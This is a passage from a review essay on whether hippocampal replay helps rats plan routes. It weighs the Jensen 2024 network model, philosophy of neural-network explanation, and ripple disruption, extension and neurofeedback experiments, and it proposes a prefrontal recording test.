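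Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review the debate and are more optimistic about trained networks. They don't think the need for finely tuned settings is fatal, because the brain could use those settings. They see the choice of target as a more serious problem, since a plain bump fits real place cells better than the required shape does.

They also find that path integration explains why the grids align, though not why they are hexagonal. Networks that only have to encode position can form hexagonal grids, but the orientations fall into two groups 30 degrees apart, which experimenters don't see in animals. When the networks also have to do path integration, the grids line up as they do in a real module. The hexagonal pattern is therefore compatible with both theories, but the alignment distinguishes them.

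A trained network can reproduce the brain's activity patterns through a different mechanism. In the brain, cells that respond to both grid position and direction of movement appear to shift the activity across a module, and measured connections are consistent with this. In standard trained networks, a separate population of units with striped patterns does most of the position tracking, and the networks can track position without their grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington consider this discrepancy unresolved.

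Even a network that predicts neural activity well may not work the way the brain does. One set of trained networks had predicted the activity of mouse entorhinal cells almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the networks' activity varied in many independent ways, which gives a regression more signals to combine when fitting the recordings. They trained the same five architectures and found that those with more varied activity had the higher published scores. They call this result preliminary, but two other groups found similar results in vision and hearing.

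The Jensen 2024 model has not had a test as broad as the one on grid cells. Jensen and colleagues varied the size of the network, the length of the rollouts and the time they took, but in every version the agent's only planning procedure was to simulate its own policy forwards. A comparable test would give networks several planning procedures, including search backwards from the goal, and count how often training favoured forward simulation.

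### Does a hard task leave only one solution?

*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) argues that matches between networks and brains are informative, mainly for networks that recognise objects. It proposes a *contravariance principle*: the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it well. A network and a brain that both succeed at a hard task are therefore more likely to work alike. The paper also uses a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. If a network trained only to recognise objects predicts the responses of visual neurons, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the network and the brain to have nothing relevant in common.

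Schaeffer and colleagues accept that we can expect a network and a brain that perform the same task to share some representations. For example, any system that can find ripe apples in colour photographs needs some internal representation of round red objects. But they object to predictions about single neurons, because a population of neurons can carry the same information in many ways. This objection applies less to the work of Jensen and colleagues, who compare simulated routes with decoded ones, not individual units with individual neurons.

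A greater difficulty is that the maze is not very demanding. Ansari's agents earned about as much reward without rollouts as with them, so the task has at least two good solutions. The researchers also supplied the rollouts, so a match with the brain can support conclusions only about what the network learned, which was when to simulate and how to use the outcome. The match is some evidence on these points, because an agent that must give up time to think has few good ways to use that time. But the same trade-off would affect when an agent does any useful kind of thinking, including kinds that don't involve the hippocampus.

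### Matching the parts

Philosophers also disagree about whether a model has to resemble the brain part by part to explain it. According to Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver hold that all explanations in neuroscience appeal to mechanisms. On their view, a model is explanatory only if its variables correspond to components and activities of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between its variables correspond to causal relations between those components. They therefore hold that a model can reproduce a behaviour without explaining it.

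Jensen and colleagues propose that the recurrent network corresponds to the prefrontal cortex and the world model to the hippocampal formation. The link to the prefrontal cortex is loose, because they use the term broadly, to include connected parts of the striatum and thalamus, and did not compare the network's units with recordings from any of these areas.

The second half is hard to reconcile with how a replay unfolds. The world model carries no activity over from one step to the next, so it can't produce a sequence alone. It predicts a square, and the recurrent network then chooses the next imagined action. Taken literally, this means the prefrontal cortex selects every step of a replay. An eight-step rollout takes 120 milliseconds, which leaves 15 milliseconds for each exchange between the two regions. In Ecker and colleagues' model of CA3, by contrast, hippocampal cells produce whole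 sequences without such guidance.

The agent also runs its rollouts on a copy of its hidden state and then returns to the original. A brain would need either to store the original state elsewhere while the same prefrontal neurons took part in the simulation, or to run the simulation on a second set of neurons. Jensen and colleagues don't identify a biological counterpart for this step.

One could reply that these are programming conveniences. Cao and Yamins argue that a neural network can be a mechanistic model at a suitable level of abstraction. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* describes a similar position, whose supporters think that some of a deep neural network's structure must represent the brain accurately but that the explanation can be incomplete. This is a fair defence, provided the theory's supporters specify in advance which parts they mean literally.

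The part of the Jensen 2024 model to take literally is the effect of a replay's outcome on prefrontal activity. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that hippocampal and prefrontal activity is coordinated during sharp-wave ripples. This coordination is compatible with their mapping between the model and the brain, but it would also occur if the hippocampus were passing memories to the cortex for storage. They make the more specific prediction that the change in prefrontal activity depends on whether the replayed route was better or worse than expected.

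Ross argues that some mathematical models can explain a system without matching it part by part. Such a model can show why systems made of different parts behave alike, and to do so it has to leave the parts out. Read this way, the comparison with human thinking times could offer a reason why any agent that loses time by thinking should think more before a long route, regardless of where in the brain the thinking happens. But an explanation that leaves out the parts can't support the claim about hippocampal replay.

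### Could, does, and how

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. The weakest is that replay *could* support planning. A stronger claim is that it *does* in animals. The most specific is that it does so because the outcome of a replay changes prefrontal activity, which then changes the animal's next choice.

The Jensen 2024 model is good evidence that replay could support planning, because simulated routes improved the agent's decisions while the network's connections stayed fixed. In the rat recordings, real replays also contained suitable routes. Jensen and colleagues often limit their conclusions to this possibility, writing that a replay-like mechanism "could, in principle, improve decision-making".

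Improving the network cannot show whether replay supports planning in animals. The evidence for that here consists of the four rat findings. Most of them are about as likely if replay serves memory or trains stored values, so on their own they only modestly support the planning explanation.

The claim about mechanism has the least support because it requires everything the other two claims require, and more. Even if replay guides the next choice, it might do so through rapid changes in the connections between neurons. The prefrontal cortex might also plan in some other way and use replay only occasionally, as *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* proposes for familiar places.

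If prefrontal activity did not depend on how good a replayed route was, Jensen and colleagues would be wrong about the mechanism, but rats might still use replay to choose where to go.

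## Does a replay change the animal's next choice?

The matched rollouts showed that a rollout changes the agent's next move. Nobody can run an equivalent test in a rat, because it would require returning the rat's brain to its state before a replay. That state includes the rat's intentions and its memory of recent events, which can influence both what it replays and where it goes.

Replay can therefore predict choice without affecting it. Suppose a rat at a fork intends to go left on half its trials and right on the other half. It replays the intended side 80% of the time. It follows its intention 90% of the time, whatever it has replayed. Then

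$$P(\text{goes left}\mid\text{replays left})=0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$$

$$P(\text{goes left}\mid\text{replays right})=0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1=0.26$$

The replays in this example do nothing, yet the rat is almost three times as likely to go left after replaying the left side.

Experimenters could solve this problem by interrupting replays at random. If they toss a coin to decide which left replays to cut off, the rat's intentions will be the same on average with and without the interruption. If replay has no effect, the rat will go left 74% of the time in both cases. If interruption lowers the figure to 60%, either the missing replay or the stimulation used to interrupt it must be responsible, and a control group that receives the same stimulation at another moment can distinguish the two. In the best-known experiments, which are less selective, researchers cut off every sharp-wave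 ripple they detect, whatever the rat is replaying.

### Cutting ripples short

In *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012) trained rats on a W-shaped track with food at the end of each arm. The rats had to visit the arms in the order centre, left, centre, right. The inbound part of the task is easy, because a rat in either outer arm always has to return to the centre. On outbound trips, the rat has to remember which outer arm it visited last and go to the other one.

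Jadhav and colleagues recorded from CA1, a part of the hippocampus, while a computer monitored the signal for ripples. When the computer detected one, it sent an electrical pulse to the fibres that carry input to CA1. The pulse ended the ripple within 25 milliseconds of its onset and suppressed firing for about 100 milliseconds. Control rats received the same pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds later, after the ripple.

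Six rats had their ripples cut short over eight days of learning, four received the delayed pulses, and four had no implant. All six rats with shortened ripples learned the outbound rule more slowly than all eight controls and scored lower on the last two days. If the treatment made no difference, the probability that those six would all rank below or all rank above the controls would be 2/3,003, or less than 0.0007, because there are 3,003 ways to choose six rats out of 14. The groups performed about equally well on inbound trips.

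The pulses did not seem to damage the hippocampus more generally. Place fields were as stable between the two runs of a day in the disrupted rats as in the controls (average correlations of 0.80 and 0.81), and the same cells became active together again during rest. Jadhav and colleagues switched three of the control rats to disruption on the ninth and tenth days, and their performance declined. Because these rats had already had eight days to learn the rule, the decline is the experiment's best sign that ripples help an animal apply what it knows, though it comes from only three rats.

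### Choosing or remembering

Even a clear deficit on outbound trips doesn't show that the rats failed because they couldn't simulate the route. Suppose a rat has just drunk in the left arm. Ripples there could store the visit. The rat then runs to the centre, where ripples could help it recall the left arm or simulate a run to the right one. If any of these steps fails, the rat may go left again. Jadhav and colleagues interrupted ripples throughout the track, so they disrupted all of these functions at once. They suggest that waking replay gives the prefrontal cortex information about past locations and possible future options, which it uses both to learn the outbound rule and to apply it.

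Disrupting ripples only at the centre well would spare storage in the outer arms, but ripples at the centre could still be storing the trip the rat has just finished. Turning the disruption on and off from trial to trial would help. If a replay guides the next choice, mistakes should appear on trials where it is missing and disappear as soon as it returns. If replay gradually builds a memory, the damage should accumulate and outlast the disruption.

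Ripples also matter when an animal has no choice to make. *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009) reports that removing ripples after training made rats worse at a spatial memory task. In *Disrupting neural activity related to awake-state sharp wave-ripple complexes prevents hippocampal learning* (2012), Nokia, Mikkonen and colleagues trained rabbits to associate a signal with a later stimulus to the eye. Between trials, they showed the rabbits a bright light, and learning was particularly poor when the light followed a ripple. The light left the ripple intact but changed the hippocampal activity after it. These rabbits had no route to plan, so waking ripples, or the activity that follows them, must also have some role in learning.

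Ripples may also maintain the map that a planner would use. In mice that learned new goal locations every day, silencing some hippocampal neurons during ripples changed those neurons' place fields. Jadhav and colleagues found no such change within a day, so a disrupted map is unlikely to explain their result, but it could affect other experiments.

### Rats that managed without ripples

Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, tested rats on three tasks whose rules they already knew but which required them to learn new information every trial or every day. In the first, a rat visited four arms of an eight-arm maze and then had to find food in the other four. In the second, the same four arms contained food all day, and the rat had to learn which ones. In the third, the rat had to learn each day the order in which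 to visit four arms. Five rats performed each task, and the researchers interrupted ripples in about a third of trials or sessions.

| Task | Measure | Ripples cut short | Delayed pulse | No pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the four remaining arms | Trials without an error | 68% | 73% | 72% |
| Return to the day's four food arms | Late trials without an error | 74% | 80% | 73% |
| Visit four arms in order | Late visits that were correct | 85% | 87% | 85% |

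None of these differences was significant. The first task is the most relevant here because the disruption changed from trial to trial within a session, so an immediate effect on choice should have been visible. Its 99% confidence intervals are 57% to 77% with ripples cut short and 63% to 81% with delayed pulses. Ripples were therefore not essential for this task, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

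Deceuninck and Kloosterman conclude that waking ripples probably act over the long term, through small effects that gradually accumulate. On this view, Jadhav's rats struggled because they were learning a new rule over several days. Deceuninck and Kloosterman also mention that ripples may support working memory only in unfamiliar tasks, with the cortex taking over once an animal is well practised. This second explanation is compatible with a role for ripples in planning, since a practised animal has less need to plan.

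There are also technical reasons for caution. The computer needed a median of 37 milliseconds to detect a ripple. By then, about a third of a long ripple and more than half of a shorter one had passed, and replay is fast enough that the part before detection could have included a useful part of a route. The experiment also included no task that ripple disruption impaired, although an earlier experiment with the same method had impaired memory for highly rewarded places.

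Some replays occur without a ripple. In the barrier maze, Widloski and Foster found that 20% to 24% of replays, depending on the criteria, had neither a ripple nor a burst of firing. These replays were more common at a random well just before the trip Home, when a rat would have most reason to plan its way around the barriers, than at the Home well. Widloski and Foster also describe them as closer to the start of movement, but that difference was not significant (P = 0.3). They warn that experiments that disrupt ripples may underestimate the effects of replay because they miss these events. The missed replays can explain only part of the result in the eight-arm maze, since replays on narrow tracks nearly always come with ripples.

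A greater limitation is that the rats on both the W-shaped track and the eight-arm maze only had to remember which arm to enter, not work out a route. A test of route planning would have to interrupt replays in a maze with changing barriers, and identify the replays by decoding their paths instead of by detecting ripples.

### Longer and more frequent ripples

Researchers have also made ripples longer. They used a virus to make CA1 neurons in rats sensitive to light, then shone light on them for 100 milliseconds whenever a computer detected a ripple, which roughly doubled the ripple's length. The task was the same alternation between outer arms, with a 20-second wait in the centre before each outbound choice. Rats with longer ripples made fewer outbound mistakes and reached 80% correct in fewer sessions. Their inbound performance did not change, and light at random moments after a ripple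 did not help.

The added activity seemed to continue the sequence already under way. Cells that fired mainly in the later part of a lengthened ripple often had place fields in the side arms, and cells with fields in the same side arm tended to fire together. This is consistent with a longer replay continuing past the junction into one of the side arms. Even without stimulation, long ripples were more common in the delay before correct choices than before mistakes. By contrast, in the 2021 experiment with the eight-arm maze and a moving goal, rats replayed arms more often before errors. The length of a replay may therefore be more useful for a choice than the number of replays.

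The experiment supports a role for replay in memory-guided choice, but its result is ambiguous in the same way as those of disruption experiments. The computer lengthened ripples after rewards as well as during the wait, so the rats may have stored the memory of their last visit better. As Deceuninck and Kloosterman point out, rats in experiments with this task learn a fixed pattern over several days, so the benefit could also come from better long-term learning.

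Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2024), in *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay rate in rats*, used reward to make ripples more frequent. Four rats had to hold their noses in a port before choosing among eight arms. On some trials, the port gave food only after a computer detected a large ripple. On others, the rats waited about as long but did not need to produce one. Ripples before the reward were about twice as frequent on the trials that required them, but they were not consistently larger.

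The rats chose an arm soon afterwards, so this seems like a good way to test whether more replay leads to a better choice. But rats trained with ripple rewards left the port sooner after receiving food, and so had fewer ripples there during that time than untrained rats. Over the whole period at the port, the difference in ripples was no longer significant. The method also rewarded ripples regardless of their content. The replays covered a range of places similar to that in the 2021 experiment, so the training did not direct the rats towards simulating a particular route.

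### Controlling what the hippocampus represents

A more specific test would be to change the place the hippocampus represents and check whether the animal's choice changes to match. Researchers can now train rats to represent places other than their current location. Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface*, did this with rats on a treadmill in a virtual arena. They first let each rat run to a series of visible goals and trained a decoder on its hippocampal activity. They then disconnected the treadmill, so the rat could move through the arena only by producing activity that the decoder classified as another location.

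Three rats learned to reach the goals in this way, while a fourth failed. They averaged about 15 seconds per goal, compared with 7 when running. The same paths would have taken much longer to reach goals at random places. In another task, the rats stayed in the middle of the arena and moved a virtual object to a goal by representing that goal, then held the object there. So rats can deliberately activate the representation of a place they want to reach, which planning requires.

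Lai and colleagues used a computer to convert this activity into movement, so their experiment does not show whether a rat's own brain uses such activity to choose a path. The activity also differed from replay. It could last for many seconds, and the rats did not depend on the bursts of population activity in which replay usually occurs.

In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) gave six rats food when their hippocampus represented the end of one particular arm of a Y-shaped maze, which the rats couldn't see from their position near the centre. The researchers changed the target arm every three days. Representations of the target were about twice as common as in sessions where the rats earned food by turning their heads. But 65% to 75% of the rewarded representations either showed only the target or jumped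 straight to it, and just 1% to 4% ran down the length of the arm, so most of what the rats learned to produce was not a simulated route.

The rats had no choice of where to go while they earned these rewards. An experimenter could add a choice by picking the target arm at random, waiting for the rat to represent it, and then letting the rat enter either arm. But a preference for the target would be hard to interpret, because the rat would have just received food for representing that arm. Coulter and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pairing a remote representation with reward was enough to change behaviour, as well as evidence that artificially activating such a representation can drive behaviour. Hippocampal activity can therefore influence what an animal does, but this doesn't mean that natural replays do so before an ordinary choice.

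A better experiment would leave the rewards unchanged and interrupt replays according to their content. *RealtimeDecoder* describes software that can decode a represented location and react within tens of milliseconds, which is less time than a typical replay takes. But replays of a left turn and a right turn begin with the same stretch of corridor, so the computer can't tell them apart until they pass the fork. If a replay lasts 200 milliseconds and passes the fork halfway, a computer that reacts in 40 milliseconds can remove at most the last 60. A maze with a short corridor before the fork and long arms after it would leave more of the replay to interrupt.

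### Sweeps ahead of a running rat

A running rat's next choice may depend on theta sequences rather than replay. In each sequence, the position represented by hippocampal activity sweeps ahead of the rat within a single cycle of the theta rhythm. The rhythm runs at roughly eight cycles a second, so a rat that takes half a second to approach a fork has time for about four sweeps. If some went left and others right, the rat could compare both options without stopping.

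Theta sequences occur closer to the choice than most replays do. In the first task of Deceuninck and Kloosterman, about 84% of ripples occurred where the rats ate and only about 10% on the central platform, although the rats slowed down there, apparently to select the next arm. Jensen and colleagues note that the current goal also affects theta sequences. If theta sequences guide the turn, this would explain why rats could choose well without ripples and why the replays before a choice often depict somewhere else.

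However, a rat can also decide before it leaves the food. In the alternation task of Jadhav and colleagues, rats whose ripples were disrupted made more outbound mistakes, even though pairs of their place cells still fired in a theta rhythm during running. Jadhav and colleagues did not analyse theta sequences themselves, but theta activity was evidently not enough to compensate for the lost ripples.

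Stimulating neurons that release acetylcholine reduced ripples and impaired alternation when researchers did it while mice were in the waiting area. The same stimulation in the arm leading to the choice did not impair alternation. This suggests that something that happens during the pause matters for alternation, though acetylcholine affects much more than ripples. *Optogenetic frequency scrambling of hippocampal theta oscillations dissociates working memory retrieval* reports that using light to scramble the theta rhythm interfered with memory retrieval. In a small group of mice exploring an open field, this did not change the power, rate or width of ripples. But scrambling theta disturbs all the activity that theta coordinates, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of forward sweeps, just as disrupting ripples doesn't isolate the effect of forward replay.

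Jensen and colleagues suggest that replay during pauses and theta sequences during movement play complementary roles. Both would work by sending the cortex feedback about upcoming places. The proposal is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test by disrupting one kind of sequence, because the other might compensate. If removing replay doesn't impair the rat's choices, the rat may have used theta sequences to correct its plan while running.

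### A test in the prefrontal cortex

The theory predicts that, between a replay and the next choice, activity in the prefrontal cortex shifts towards the replayed route if that route is better than expected and away from it if it is worse. Testing this would require recording from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex at the same time.

Researchers would first train a decoder to read the rat's next step from prefrontal activity. For each replay $i$, they would then measure $\Delta_i$, the change in the decoded preference for the first replayed step from just before the replay to just after it. They would also need a score $R_i$ for the replayed route, based for instance on whether it reaches the goal and how long it is, and an estimate $b_i$ of how good a route the rat could expect at that moment. The simplest analysis would fit a line:

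$$\Delta_i=\alpha+\beta\,(R_i-b_i)+\text{noise}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how much the shift depends on the quality of the route, and $\alpha$ is the average shift after a route that is exactly as good as expected. The competing views predict different results:

| View | Prefrontal shift after a better route | Prefrontal shift after a worse route | Effect of interrupting the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
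| The outcome of replay guides the next choice | Towards the replayed step | Away from it | The next choice changes |
| Replay reflects a decision already made | Little or none | Little or none | The next choice stays the same |
| Replay passes memories to the cortex | Towards the replayed path | Also towards it | Later memory suffers |
| Replay trains stored values | Possibly none at first | Possibly none at first | Later choices suffer |

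The theory of Jensen and colleagues requires a positive $\beta$ and an $\alpha$ near zero in the equation. If replay only transfers memories, $\alpha$ should be positive and $\beta$ near zero. Replay that trains stored values is harder to rule out, because $\beta$ would also be positive if those values changed immediately and the prefrontal cortex used them. Researchers would then have to test whether the effect lasts until the next day to tell the two explanations apart.

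The rats would need to replay both good and bad routes, so the recording should begin soon after the goal or the barriers move. The researchers would also have to compare good and bad replays that began with the same decoded preference. For example, a rat that usually favours right might briefly lean left and replay the left route. Its preference will tend to return to the right even if the replay did nothing, and if left routes are usually bad, this return will look like a response to a bad route. Matching the replays would reduce this problem. It is the nearest a recording can come to the matched rollouts in the agent, though a decoder can't capture everything in the rat's brain that might affect both the replay and the choice. Randomly interrupting some replays would be a stronger test, because the prefrontal shift should disappear along with the replay if the replay causes it.

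Jensen and colleagues think this test would be most natural in rodents, but suggest researchers could also use MEG to look for effects of replay on the human cortex.

Widloski and Foster cite evidence that, during ripples, individual prefrontal neurons respond differently depending on which arm of a Y-shaped maze the hippocampus replays, but don't distinguish between locations within the arm. This signal is coarser than the list of imagined actions that the agent receives, but it would be enough to favour one side at a fork. Neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a major source of dopamine, also fire when a replay reaches a rewarded location. Their firing could mark a simulated route as good, but it could equally train stored values.

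Such findings show that information about a replay is available outside the hippocampus. They don't test whether replays of a good route and a bad one push prefrontal activity in opposite directions. Nalluru and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex may also help to structure hippocampal sequences. This would be compatible with the theory of Jensen and colleagues, in which the two regions influence each other.

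Some replays occur without ripples, which could complicate the theory. Widloski and Foster propose that ripples send selected parts of a replay to the rest of the brain, while replays without ripples may maintain the hippocampal map and its connections to the cortex. If only replays with ripples can change prefrontal activity, many of the replays before a trip Home would have little effect on the choice. The paired recording could also test this by comparing the prefrontal shift after equally good replays with and without a ripple.
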